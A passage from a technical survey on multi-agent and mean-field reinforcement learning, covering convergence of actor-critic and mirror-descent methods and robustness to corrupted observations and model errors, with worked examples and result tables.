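Roughly, actions become less rewarding as they become more popular. In the road game, the sum is $-2(m-m')^2$ for two shares $m$ and $m'$, so the game is strictly monotone.

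A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ were both equilibria, a player could not gain by switching from $\mu$ to $\nu$ when the crowd is at $\mu$, or from $\nu$ to $\mu$ when the crowd is at $\nu$. Adding these two inequalities shows that the sum above is at least zero, but strict monotonicity makes it negative unless $\mu = \nu$.

Fictitious play uses this structure by having agents respond to the average of all past rounds, as the harvesters did when their effort converged to 0.5. In the road game, the shares on the wide road in the first four rounds are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Each new round moves the average less, and after $n$ rounds the average is within $1/n$ of the equilibrium. In 2020, Perrin and colleagues proved that exploitability in a continuous-time version falls in proportion to $1/t$ in monotone games.

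The average policy converges, but the latest best response keeps switching between the two roads, so the agents must deploy the average. Averaging is easy when policies are stored as tables of probabilities. It is harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters generally does not give the average of their policies.

Mirror descent avoids the averaging. Each agent adds up its Q-values over the rounds and plays a Boltzmann policy on the total:

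$$y_{k+1}(a) = y_k(a) + \eta\, Q_k(a), \qquad \pi_{k+1}(a) \propto e^{\,y_{k+1}(a)}.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1 and commuters who start evenly split, the share on the wide road rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.68 and then 0.71, approaching 0.75. There is no bias, because the odds keep changing until both roads give the same reward. Perolat and colleagues proved in 2021 that a continuous-time version converges under monotonicity.

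Monotonicity excludes games in which agents gain from doing what others do. In a population version of the Stag Hunt, for example, the reward for hunting stag rises with the number of agents who hunt it. That game has several equilibria, and these theorems don't cover it. The proofs also usually require that the population affect only rewards, not how agents move from state to state.

### When the crowd matters little

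The third approach restricts how strongly the agents depend on each other. Suppose the best response changes by at most $L_1$ times the change in the distribution, and the distribution changes by at most $L_2$ times the change in everyone's policy. If $L_1 L_2 < 1$, the plain loop is a contraction and converges to the only equilibrium. Guo and colleagues relied on an assumption of this kind.

The effort example from the section on selfish and cooperative solutions shows how restrictive this condition is. Effort cycled there because the best response $1 - m$ turns any error in the guess into an equal and opposite one. If crowding had half the effect, the best response would be $1 - m/2$, errors would halve in every round, and effort would settle at 2/3. So the loop works when the crowd matters little, which is also when ignoring the crowd would do the least harm. In games with finitely many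 states and actions, Cui and Koeppl's result implies that exact best responses never meet the condition in any nontrivial case, so the agents also have to smooth their responses.

### One algorithm, two destinations

The loop finishes each best response before it touches the distribution. Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Infinite Horizon Mean Field Problems in Continuous Spaces*, instead updated both at every step, building on their earlier Q-learning method. Their actor-critic algorithm follows a single agent. In state $X_n$ the actor draws an action $A_n$. A simulator returns a cost and a next state, computed as if the rest of the population had the current estimated distribution $\mu_n$. The critic and the actor make their usual updates from the temporal-difference error, and the agent's new state serves to update the estimate. The 2023 algorithm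 stores the estimate as a learned score function (the gradient of the logarithm of the density) and draws samples of the crowd from it. Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, use a simpler version, which moves the estimate directly a little towards the new state:

$$\mu_{n+1} = \mu_n + \rho^{\mu}_n\big(\mathbf{1}_{X_{n+1}} - \mu_n\big).$$

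Here $\mathbf{1}_{X_{n+1}}$ is a distribution with all its weight on $X_{n+1}$, and $\rho^{\mu}_n$ is the learning rate. The estimate is therefore a running record of the states one agent has visited. It can stand in for the population's distribution because, under suitable conditions, the states one agent visits over a long time have the same distribution as the states of many agents at one time.

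The ratio of the learning rates determines which problem the algorithm solves. If the distribution changes much more slowly than the actor and critic, it stays nearly constant while they learn, and the agent finds its best response to it. The distribution then drifts towards the one this response produces, and the agent keeps adjusting. They can settle only at a mean-field equilibrium. If the distribution changes much faster, it adjusts to the current policy before the actor and critic change noticeably. The algorithm then evaluates each policy under the distribution that policy would produce, as a planner does.

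In the effort example, a slow estimate $m$ gives the agent time to reach its best response $1 - m$. The estimate then follows

$$m \leftarrow m + \rho\,\big[(1 - m) - m\big],$$

which multiplies its distance from 1/2 by $1 - 2\rho$ at every step. With $\rho = 1$ this is the original loop, and the distance changes sign forever. With $\rho = 0.1$ it shrinks by a fifth each time, and effort settles at the selfish 1/2.

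When the estimate $m$ updates quickly, it equals $a$ by the time the learner evaluates an effort $a$. The learner therefore maximises the planner's payoff, which is highest at the cooperative effort of 1/3.

Speed alone is not quite enough, though. Suppose everyone's effort is 0.3 and the learner briefly tries 0.4 while the crowd stays at 0.3. Its payoff rises from 0.165 to 0.2, so it works harder, and a series of such trials leads back to 1/2. To stay at 0.3, the learner has to compare an effort of 0.3 in a crowd at 0.3 with an effort of 0.4 in a crowd at 0.4. The payoff then falls from 0.165 to 0.16.

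The cooperative version therefore needs more than one distribution. Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023) discovered this while proving, in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, that the Q-learning method converges with finitely many states and actions. They ended up with one algorithm for the game and another for the control problem, which keeps a separate distribution for each state-action pair. How close either algorithm gets to the true solution depends on how much the policies are smoothed.

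A third learning rate handles populations made up of many large groups that cooperate internally and compete with one another. *Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) proved convergence for this case. The learner updates its estimate of its own group's distribution quickly and its estimate of the whole population's distribution slowly. If half the crowding in the effort example came from an agent's own group and half from the whole population, each group would account only for the crowding it causes among its own members and would choose an effort of 0.4.

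### The convergence proof of November 2025

Fouque and colleagues extended the theory to actor-critic learning with continuous states and actions. An actor-critic method has three learning rates, $\rho^V$ for the critic, $\rho^\Pi$ for the actor and $\rho^\mu$ for the distribution. All three must fall to zero, and so must the ratio of each to the next faster one:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{game:}&\quad \rho^{\mu} \ll \rho^{\Pi} \ll \rho^{V},\\ \text{control:}&\quad \rho^{\Pi} \ll \rho^{V} \ll \rho^{\mu}. \end{aligned}$$

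In both cases the critic updates faster than the actor, so the actor always works with an up-to-date evaluation of its policy. The cases differ only in how fast the distribution updates relative to the actor and critic.

The proof works from the fastest quantity to the slowest. It treats the slower ones as constants, shows or assumes that the fastest one settles, puts the result into the equations for the next one, and continues. This requires several assumptions:

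- Under every allowed policy, the population forgets its starting point, and it does so faster than the crowd's influence on movement can amplify differences. Each policy then leads to exactly one long-run distribution.
- The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, so its output is linear in the parameters it learns. This excludes ordinary neural networks.
- The remaining quantities have a single resting point that they reach from any start.

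The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption. In the game, the theorem assumes that the slowly moving distribution has exactly one resting point, so it does not apply when there are several equilibria. In the control problem, the first assumption is enough to prove that the fast distributions settle, but the theorem still assumes that the actor and critic do. The theorem is best read as describing where these algorithms end up if they converge.

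For the cooperative case, the algorithm divides the states and actions into intervals. Each pair of a state interval and an action interval is a bin, with its own simulated path, distribution and critic. The path uses the midpoint of the action interval as its action whenever it is in the state interval, and follows the current policy elsewhere. The value of a state is the lowest cost among the bins for that state. In the effort example, ten bins for efforts between 0 and 1 would select 0.35 instead of 1/3, a payoff loss of less than 0.3%. But with ten intervals for each dimension, a robot with three position coordinates and three controls would need a million bins.

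The last step of this proof is the least secure. Fouque and colleagues identify the limit with the social optimum by letting the number of bins go to infinity. But as the state intervals narrow, changing the action inside one of them moves the distribution less and less. The path for that bin then encounters almost the same distribution as under the current policy, so the algorithm compares actions as a selfish agent would, with the distribution nearly fixed. The published argument does not rule out this problem.

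### The linear-quadratic tests

Fouque and colleagues tested both algorithms on a problem with a known solution. Each agent steers a number $X$ with a control $\alpha$ and pays, per unit of time,

$$\tfrac12\alpha^2 + 0.25\,(X - 1.5\,m)^2 + 0.5\,(X - 0.6)^2 + m^2,$$

where $m$ is the population's average position. An agent thus wants to be near 0.6 and near one and a half times the average, and everyone pays when the average is far from zero. A selfish agent cannot change $m$ and ignores the last term. At the equilibrium the average is 0.8, while a planner would bring it down to 0.192. Once the population has settled, selfish agents pay about 0.76 per unit of time and cooperating agents about 0.18, so selfishness makes the problem four times as costly.

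The table gives the range of errors over four settings of the actor's and critic's learning rates.

| | Selfish game | Cooperative control |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average position | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Error in the average | 0.028 to 0.036 | 0.044 to 0.053 |
| Error in the control | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.057 to 0.075 |
| Error in the value | 0.046 to 0.058 | 0.049 to 0.065 |

An error of 0.05 is about a quarter of the cooperative average, so the cooperative solution is only roughly right. But the two solutions are 0.608 apart, so the algorithm clearly reached the intended one each time. In a two-dimensional version, using bins gave a considerably better cooperative distribution than the 2023 algorithm did.

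The tests went beyond the theorem by using neural networks and a critic that learned only two to five times as fast as the actor. The proof requires that ratio to grow without limit. The cooperative algorithm also worked with just six state intervals. One likely reason is that it updated its distribution estimate with a learning rate of 0.01, so the estimate mainly reflected the last hundred or so steps. The estimate therefore followed the learner's own path, and the learner incurred the costs of being in a population that copied it.

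For the selfish game, the corresponding rate was one millionth. Keeping the crowd almost fixed in this way means that the estimate needs about 700,000 steps to close half of any gap.

### Learning at fixed relative speeds

Learning is slow and hard to tune when the ratios between learning rates vanish. Zhou, Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow*, proved convergence for the selfish problem with fixed ratios. Their method, abbreviated MFAC, is unrelated to MF-AC. They describe learning as a continuous flow in which the actor, the critic and the distribution change together at speeds $\beta_a$, $\beta_c$ and $\beta_\mu$.

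The actor moves in the direction that lowers the cost estimated by the critic, and the critic moves towards the true values of the current policy. The distribution moves towards the one that the current policy would produce, along the shortest path in the sense of optimal transport. This is like pairing each agent in the estimated crowd with one in the target crowd to minimize the total squared distance, then moving each agent straight towards its partner.

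The proof adds up three errors, with a weight on the last. They are the extra cost of the current policy compared with the best response, the critic's error, and the distance between the estimated distribution and the one the policy produces. If all three are zero, the flow has reached an equilibrium. Each error shrinks by itself but grows when the other two quantities move. If the critic is fast enough compared with the actor, and the distribution slow enough, the shrinking wins, and the total error $L$ satisfies

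$$\frac{dL}{d\tau} \le -c\,L, \qquad c = \tfrac12\min\{c_a\beta_a,\; c_c\beta_c,\; c_\mu\beta_\mu\},$$

where $\tau$ is learning time and $c_a$, $c_c$ and $c_\mu$ are positive constants. The error therefore falls exponentially, at a rate that the slowest part determines.

In the effort example, the flow without a critic is $\dot a = \beta_a(1 - m - a)$ and $\dot m = \beta_\mu(a - m)$. Both $a$ and $m$ converge to 1/2 for any positive speeds $\beta_a$ and $\beta_\mu$, even if the distribution moves much faster than the actor. A fast distribution does not make the actor cooperative, because the actor follows the gradient of its own payoff given the current crowd.

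The theorem assumes that the equilibrium is unique, that random noise affects the agents in every direction, and that each agent's choice of action is a strongly concave problem with a single optimum. It also assumes that the policy, the critic and the distribution stay smooth and bounded throughout training. A designer cannot check this last condition from the game alone, because it depends on how learning proceeds.

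The theorem does not cover the practical algorithm, which uses neural networks and discrete steps. In a model of banks that lend to one another, the algorithm came within 0.05% of the exact cost and 2.5% of the exact control after 18 minutes on one graphics card. The logarithm of the errors fell roughly in a straight line early in training, which is consistent with exponential convergence. Performance became much worse when the distribution moved very slowly. The actor's update uses the derivatives of the cost and the dynamics, so this algorithm requires a known model, unlike the two-timescale methods.

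### Including the harm to others in the gradient

Another way to reach the cooperative solution is to add the missing term to the actor's update. Frikha, Germain and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Critic learning for mean-field control in continuous time*, derived a policy gradient for agents that randomise their actions and receive an entropy bonus. Their formula covers problems in which only the distribution of states matters. But in the effort example, payoffs depend on the average action, and the noise agents add to explore becomes part of the crowd's behaviour.

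Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies*, therefore let the policy $\varphi_\theta$ choose a single action for each time, state and distribution. Noise serves only to collect data during training. In shortened notation, their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\int_0^T e^{-\beta s}\,(\partial_\theta \varphi_\theta)^{\top}\Big[\partial_a q + \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\,\partial_\nu q\Big]\,ds,$$

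where $q$ measures how much better an action is than the current policy, per unit of time. The term $\partial_a q$ is the effect of an agent's action on its own return. The second term averages, over all other agents, how much they gain or lose when this agent's action shifts the distribution of actions.

For the effort example, the first term is $1 - m - a$, which alone leads to the selfish solution. The second is $-a$, because when the average rises, each other agent loses in proportion to its own effort. With $m = a$, the terms sum to $1 - 3a$, which is zero at the cooperative 1/3. The learner doesn't need bins or a fast distribution, but its critic must estimate how payoffs depend on the whole distribution of actions.

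Cheng and colleagues proved that the formula is correct, but not that an algorithm based on it converges. They tested the algorithm with neural networks and 50 simulated agents that had to align their velocities. In a linear-quadratic version of this problem, the algorithm approached the known optimum faster than an older actor-critic method and a Q-learning method, although both used formulas tailored to that version. Exploring with noise on the policy's parameters was unstable unless the noise level was just right. Noise on the actions was more reliable here, but it slowed learning in some problems where the distribution of actions matters.

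### Networks, samples and finite groups

The theorems cover less than the experiments do.

| Work | What it proves | Neural networks | Sampled data | Finite population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angiuli and colleagues, Q-learning | Convergence to either solution, finite spaces | No, tables | Yes | No |
| Fouque and colleagues | Convergence to either solution, continuous spaces | Tests only | Argument sketched | No |
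| Zhou and colleagues | Exponential convergence to the equilibrium | Tests only | Tests only, with a known model | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Gradient formula for the social optimum | Tests only | Tests only | Tests with 50 agents |

Fouque and colleagues rely on the earlier argument for finite spaces to support the sampled version, and they leave out the details. In the two-timescale methods, "sampled data" means data from a simulator that can respond as if the crowd had whatever distribution the learner currently estimates. The learner does not need formulas for costs or movement, but it does need this simulator, because a real road or market offers only the crowd that is actually there.

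Linear-quadratic control is the main exception for finite groups of agents. Carmona and Laurière include a model-free policy gradient method for it that learns from a simulator with finitely many agents. None of these results covers MF-AC, which trains neural networks on finite groups and replays old data.

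## From 2019: Actor-critic methods that withstand corrupted observations and wrong models

The convergence proofs in the last section assume that agents observe their states correctly and that the simulator behaves like the world. A dirty camera or a road slicker than the simulated one breaks these assumptions. An agent's partners may also behave differently from those it trained with.

*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) sorts errors by the part of the Markov game they affect: observations, actions, rewards or transition probabilities. An agent with a wrong observation misjudges the current state, though the next state still depends on the true one. An agent with a wrong transition model misjudges the effects of its actions, even when it knows the current state. Wrong rewards can affect only training,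 because a trained policy does not take rewards as input.

Agrawal and colleagues train agents against two kinds of error at once, and raise the noise a little each time the agents succeed at the current level. They define their goal in terms of the worst case but train with random noise. The other methods in this section search for the worst error within limits the designer sets.

### Preparing for the worst partner

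M3DDPG, which Shihui Li and colleagues published in 2019, deals with the behaviour of other agents. It extends the centralised-critic method MADDPG, whose agents learn the action that works best with what the others' policies actually choose. An M3DDPG agent assumes that the others are all trying to hurt it:

$$\max_{a_i}\ \min_{a_{-i}}\ Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation when actions are continuous, so M3DDPG moves the other agents' actions one small step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest and trains the agent on the result.

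How cautious the agent is determines whether it can still cooperate. In the Stag Hunt of Leibo and colleagues, hunting is better than foraging only if the partner hunts more than half the time. Suppose the partner always hunts. A player that guards against a drop to 80% will still hunt, but one that guards against a drop to 40% will forage, and cooperation ends.

### RoMFAC's worst-case objective

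M3DDPG has no defence against corrupted observations. Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, found that MF-AC, the mean-field actor-critic of 2018, is also sensitive to them, and changed how its actor learns. They suppose that an attacker can shift every number in an agent's observation by up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Rewards and transitions still follow the true state $s$. Agent $i$ should then maximise its return under the worst observation $\hat s_i$ that the attacker can produce:

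$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \min_{\hat s_i}\ \sum_{a_i} \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid \hat s_i, \bar a_i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i)\big].$$

The actor receives the false observation, but the critic evaluates its actions in the true state. Only the actor has to be robust, because agents do not use the critic after training. The formula assumes the agent still has the correct mean action $\bar a_i$, though a faulty sensor could also miscount the neighbours.

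Zhou and Liu replace the inner minimum with an easier search. They look for the observation that makes the agent least likely to take its usual action, not the one that costs it the most reward. If $z_i$ is the action with the highest probability in the true state, the action loss is

$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta_i) = \max_{\hat s_i}\ \big[-\log \pi_{\theta_i}(z_i \mid \hat s_i, \bar a_i)\big].$$

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on neural networks. It starts from the true state, moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any shift larger than $\epsilon$, and repeats. The actor then minimises

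$$-J(\theta_i) + \mu\, L_{\text{act}}(\theta_i),$$

where $J$ is its ordinary MF-AC objective on clean states and $\mu$ is a weight. For example, if the worst observation lowers the probability of the usual action to 0.3, the loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

The action loss measures how much the agent's action probabilities shift, but not how much the shift reduces expected value. Suppose an agent always takes an action worth 10, and its alternatives are worth 9.9 and −100. A false observation that moves 90% of the probability to the action worth 9.9 lowers expected value by only 0.09 but produces a loss of 2.30. Another that moves 5% of the probability to the action worth −100 lowers expected value by 5.5 but produces a loss of only 0.05. The search would select the less harmful observation, and training would concentrate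 on it.

### A weight that keeps returning to zero

If $\mu$ is too large, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small, the action loss has no effect. Robust methods for single agents often keep the weight fixed and gradually enlarge the perturbations. Zhou and Liu got poor results this way when the inputs were not images, so they fix the size of the perturbations and vary the weight.

For the first $M_0$ rounds the weight is zero, and the agents train as in ordinary MF-AC until their behaviour is stable. Several loops of $M_1$ rounds follow. In each one, the weight rises steadily from zero to a ceiling $\bar\mu$, stays there, and drops back to zero when the next loop begins. In round $m > M_0$ it is

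$$\mu(m) = \bar\mu\;\frac{\min\{(m - M_0) \bmod M_1,\ \omega M_1\}}{\omega M_1},$$

where $\omega$ is the share of the loop during which the weight rises. With loops of 1,000 rounds and $\omega = 0.5$, it reaches the ceiling after 500 rounds. The agents can thus try new behaviour while the weight is low and make it robust as the weight rises. RoMFAC uses three loops.

### The bound on lost value

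Zhou and Liu also prove a bound on the damage an attack can do. Let $V_i^{\text{clean}}(s)$ be agent $i$'s value when it sees the true state while the attacker deceives some of the others, and $V_i^{\text{attacked}}(s)$ its value when the attacker deceives it too. Then

$$\max_s\big[V_i^{\text{clean}}(s) - V_i^{\text{attacked}}(s)\big] \le \zeta\, \max_{s,\hat s_i} D_{TV}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid \hat s_i)\big),$$

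$$\zeta = 2\Big(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big) R_{\max}.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. An agent that acts almost the same on true and false observations therefore loses little.

The action loss limits this distance. If the loss has a true maximum of $L$, the agent takes its usual action with probability at least $e^{-L}$ on every allowed observation, so the distance is at most $1 - e^{-L}$. But with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a largest reward of 5, the constant $\zeta$ is 3,810, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is then informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 5%, which corresponds to an action loss of about 0.05. The bound also depends on the worst case over all states, while training covers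 only the states the agents visit, and PGD may miss the worst observation even in those states.

Another of their conclusions does not follow. They prove that, for fixed policies, repeated updates lead to a unique worst-case value. From this they infer that the worst perturbation is unique, and therefore that the action loss converges. But two false observations can lead an agent to the same bad action and the same value, so the worst perturbation need not be unique. Even if it were, that would not show that training converges, because the policy changes with every update. The error does not affect the method, since training does not need a unique worst perturbation.

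### The Battle and Pursuit tests

In the Battle game, 64 agents trained with each method fought 50 rounds against 64 opponents trained with another algorithm, advantage actor-critic. The attacker had full access to the trained networks, took ten projected gradient descent (PGD) steps for each false observation, and could shift each input by up to 0.075. In Pursuit, 32 predators try to surround 64 prey and earn a reward of 1 each time they attack one.

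The table compares MF-AC and RoMFAC with three variants. In each loop, the fixed-weight variants increase the perturbation size instead of the weight.

| Method | Battle win rate, clean | Battle win rate, all 64 attacked | Pursuit reward, clean | Pursuit reward, all 32 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-AC | 0.66 | 0.00 | 3,674 | 1,089 |
| Fixed weight, one loop | 0.52 | 0.24 | 3,036 | 3,015 |
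| Fixed weight, three loops | 0.30 | 0.24 | 3,619 | 3,555 |
| RoMFAC, one loop | 0.52 | 0.26 | 3,282 | 3,172 |
| RoMFAC, three loops | 1.00 | 0.90 | 3,845 | 3,714 |

MF-AC already lost every battle when the attacker deceived half the army, and its agents attacked empty cells. In Pursuit, its agents scattered instead of encircling the prey, and its reward fell by 70%, compared with only 3% for RoMFAC.

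Raising the weight three times worked far better than raising it once, but each loop adds training rounds, so the three-loop version also trained for longer. Longer training probably does not explain the whole gain, because extra loops did not improve the fixed-weight variant in Battle, though they did in Pursuit.

RoMFAC also won every battle with clean observations, so something besides robustness must have improved its policy. The action loss may have made the agents more decisive. An agent that takes its usual action with probability 0.6 has a loss of at least 0.51 even without an attack, and it can reduce this loss by raising that probability. Zhou and Liu did not test this explanation.

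The results probably overstate how robust RoMFAC is in general. Its agents were tested against the same kind of attack they had trained against, and an attacker that targeted their reward directly might do more damage. The opponents always saw clean observations, which made the test harder for the attacked army, but the results don't show what happens when something like fog affects both sides. Zhou and Liu also report only one trained model per method, and 45 wins in 50 rounds is consistent with a true win rate from about 79% to 96%.

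### When no equilibrium exists

Suppose two drones reach a fork where only one passage is open, and the team earns a point for each drone that takes it. An attacker can make the opening appear on either side, regardless of which side is open. The table shows one drone's expected points under the worst-case attack.

| Drone's policy | Left passage open | Right passage open |
|---|---|---|
| Go where the opening appears | 0 | 0 |
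| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that when an attacker corrupts what agents see, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

The drones and their attackers also have no equilibrium, if an equilibrium requires that no one could gain by switching in either state. In equilibrium, a drone must go left on every observation its attacker shows when the left passage is open, and right on every observation the attacker shows when the right passage is open. Otherwise, the drone could gain by switching. The attacker would therefore have to show different observations in the two states. But then it could send the drone the wrong way by swapping them, so this is not an equilibrium.

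In an ordinary Markov game, one can find an equilibrium for each state and combine them into a policy. This method fails here because a policy assigns actions to observations, and the same observation may occur in two states that require different actions. Limiting the attacker to small shifts makes this confusion rarer, but it can still occur near the point where the right action changes.

Zhou and Liu state the same result for their version of the game. Han and colleagues' own counterexample to the existence of equilibria is mistaken. Its two agents earn a reward for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If both choose at random, neither agent can change the chance of a match by switching strategy alone, so random play is an equilibrium. The drone example avoids this problem because each drone's success depends only on its own choice.

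### A weaker goal and its actor-critic

Han and colleagues therefore propose a goal that is always attainable with finitely many states and actions. A robust agent policy maximises the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)\Big],$$

where $\chi$ is the attackers' policy. If the left passage is open 70% of the time, the robust policy is always to go left, which earns each drone 0.7 points on average. The drones then ignore their sensors and fail whenever the right passage is open. The definition also requires all agents to share one reward, so it does not address conflicts of interest.

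The RMA3C algorithm gives each agent an adversary network alongside its actor. The adversary receives the true state and selects a false one within the allowed distance, and the actor chooses its action based on the false state. A critic estimates the team's return from the true state and the joint action. Training updates the actors to raise this estimate and the adversaries to lower it, so the adversaries target the reward directly, unlike RoMFAC's attack. The existence theorem does not show that training the networks against each other in this way finds the robust policy.

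The main test was a navigation task in which three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of a popular policy-gradient method.

| Method | Accurate observations | Random noise | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
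| RMA3C | not reported | −390 | −401 |

The adversary did more damage than random noise in every case, so testing with random noise alone can make agents look more robust than they are. M3DDPG lost nearly as much as MADDPG, so preparing for bad partners gave little protection against bad observations. RMA3C did much better, although its agents had trained alongside the same adversary. Without a figure for accurate observations, we cannot tell how much the protection lowers performance when the sensors work.

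RMA3C is practical only for small teams, because its critic takes every agent's action as input. Han and colleagues tested it with up to six agents.

### Robust Markov games

A small error in the model of the environment can also change an equilibrium completely. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) construct a game between a fisherman and an authority that punishes illegal fishing. The fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. The equilibrium they compute leads to no punishments when one parameter of the environment is 0.051, but to a revoked licence when it is 0.049.

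In a robust Markov game, each agent prepares for every model close to a nominal one, $P^0$, such as the simulator. Agent $i$ allows the next-state probabilities to differ from the nominal ones by a total variation distance of up to $\sigma_i$. Its worst-case value with $h$ marking the time step is

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \min_{P}\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,V_{i,h+1}(s')\Big].$$

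Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one worth 0. Its nominal value is 9. With $\sigma_i = 0.1$, the probability of reaching the better state drops to 0.8 under the worst model, so the value falls to 8.

Robust Markov games always have a Nash equilibrium under standard conditions, while games with corrupted observations may not. Agents in a robust Markov game see the true state, so they can choose a separate response for each one. The worst model can also differ independently for every state and joint action. One can therefore find an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step, replacing each payoff with its worst-case value and solving the resulting table. This independence makes the agents pessimistic, because they prepare for everything to go wrong at once, even if real errors, such as those caused by a slippery road, would follow a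 pattern.

The worst-case model may also differ between agents. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player may plan for an environment that favours the other, so their worst-case values no longer add up to zero. Computing a Nash equilibrium then becomes as hard as in general-sum games, for which no efficient method is known. Correlated equilibria are still easy to compute.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm, DR-NVI, draws samples for every state, joint action and time step from a simulator of the nominal model. It estimates the transition probabilities and then works backwards as above. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of a robust equilibrium is at most

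$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\Big\},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps and $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$. They also prove a lower bound for any algorithm, which is the same except that the largest $A_i$ replaces the product.

DR-NVI is therefore close to optimal except in how it scales with the number of agents. For ten agents with five actions each, the two bounds differ by a factor of about two million.

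Under these bounds, robustness does not increase the number of samples needed. With 100 steps and $\sigma_i = 0.1$ for every agent, DR-NVI needs about a tenth as many samples as the comparable method for ordinary Markov games. A pessimistic agent plans as if each step leads to the worst state with probability at least $\sigma_i$, whatever it does. This brings the values of different states closer together, which makes them easier to estimate.

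These results are theoretical. They assume finitely many states and actions and a simulator that can start from any state and joint action. The performance guarantee holds only if the real environment is within the chosen distance of the nominal one.

### Cooperating populations against a disturbance

Mean-field models can avoid the growth in the number of joint actions as agents are added. In *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uz Zaman, Laurière and colleagues (2024) consider a large team that shares one cost. States respond linearly to actions, costs are quadratic, and each agent knows its own state and the population average. Besides random noise with a known distribution, the agents face an unmodelled disturbance that may be adversarial.

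The goal is a controller that keeps the team's cost below $\kappa^2$ times the total size of the noise and disturbance, whatever the disturbance does. (The original notation for $\kappa$ is $\gamma$, which here denotes the discount factor.) This becomes a zero-sum game in which the team lowers the cost and the disturbance raises it but incurs a penalty of $\kappa^2$ times its own squared size. With infinitely many agents, it is a mean-field-type game between two planners, one controlling the team and the other the disturbances.

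Suppose that a team is at distance 1 from its target and has one step to correct its position. It applies a correction $u$, a disturbance $w$ pushes it away, and the game's payoff is

$$u^2 + (1 - u + w)^2 - \kappa^2 w^2.$$

Without a disturbance, the best correction is $1/2$. With $\kappa^2 = 2$, the robust correction is $2/3$, which raises the cost from 0.50 to about 0.56 if there is no disturbance but lowers it from 1.25 to 1.14 if there is a disturbance of 0.5. If $\kappa^2$ is below 1, the disturbance can raise the payoff without limit, and no controller can guarantee that level.

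The general model has a similar condition on $\kappa$ and splits into two separate problems, one for the population average and one for each agent's distance from it. uz Zaman and colleagues prove that if the infinite team meets the required level with a margin proportional to $1/N$, the same controller works for $N$ agents.

Their learning algorithm works backwards from the last time step. At each step it alternately adjusts the controller to lower the cost and the disturbance to raise it. It estimates both gradients by slightly changing the parameters and comparing the costs, so it needs neither a critic nor a known model. Working backwards ensures that each step has a single solution, and the algorithm provably comes close to it. The errors from later steps also stay limited.

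In tests on artificial problems with 1,000 simulated agents and three time steps, the algorithm's error fell, though noisily. In a comparison that used exact gradients, a version of MADDPG that adjusted all time steps at once first diverged and then recovered, and it took longer as the number of steps grew. The tests measured only how close the algorithms came to the known solution, so they don't show how well a team copes with a real disturbance.

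### Robust mean-field games

Selfish agents in a large population need a robust equilibrium instead. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) defines one for games without a fixed end, made up of a policy, a population distribution and a transition model. The policy must have the best worst-case value given the distribution, the model must be a worst case for that policy, and the distribution must stay the same when everyone follows the policy under that model. Wang proves that this equilibrium exists if states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded, and the rewards and the set of allowed models change continuously with the distribution.

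The equilibrium policy is usually close to an equilibrium for a large finite group, but Wang shows that in robust games it may be far from one, however large the group is.

For example, suppose that each of many radios is either quiet or noisy, and the allowed models let any radio switch at any time. At every step, a radio either uses a shield and loses 1 unit of reward, or goes without one and loses twice the share of radios that are noisy. Its own mode does not affect its reward. In one robust mean-field equilibrium, all radios are quiet and none uses a shield. This equilibrium assumes the worst model for a representative radio's own transitions but holds the crowd fixed, so the radio's calculated loss without a shield is zero.

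In the finite game, the worst case for one radio also covers the transitions of all the others, so every radio might turn noisy after the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an unshielded radio then loses 18 in total, while a shield costs 10. Buying a shield would therefore improve each radio's worst case by 8, regardless of the group's size.

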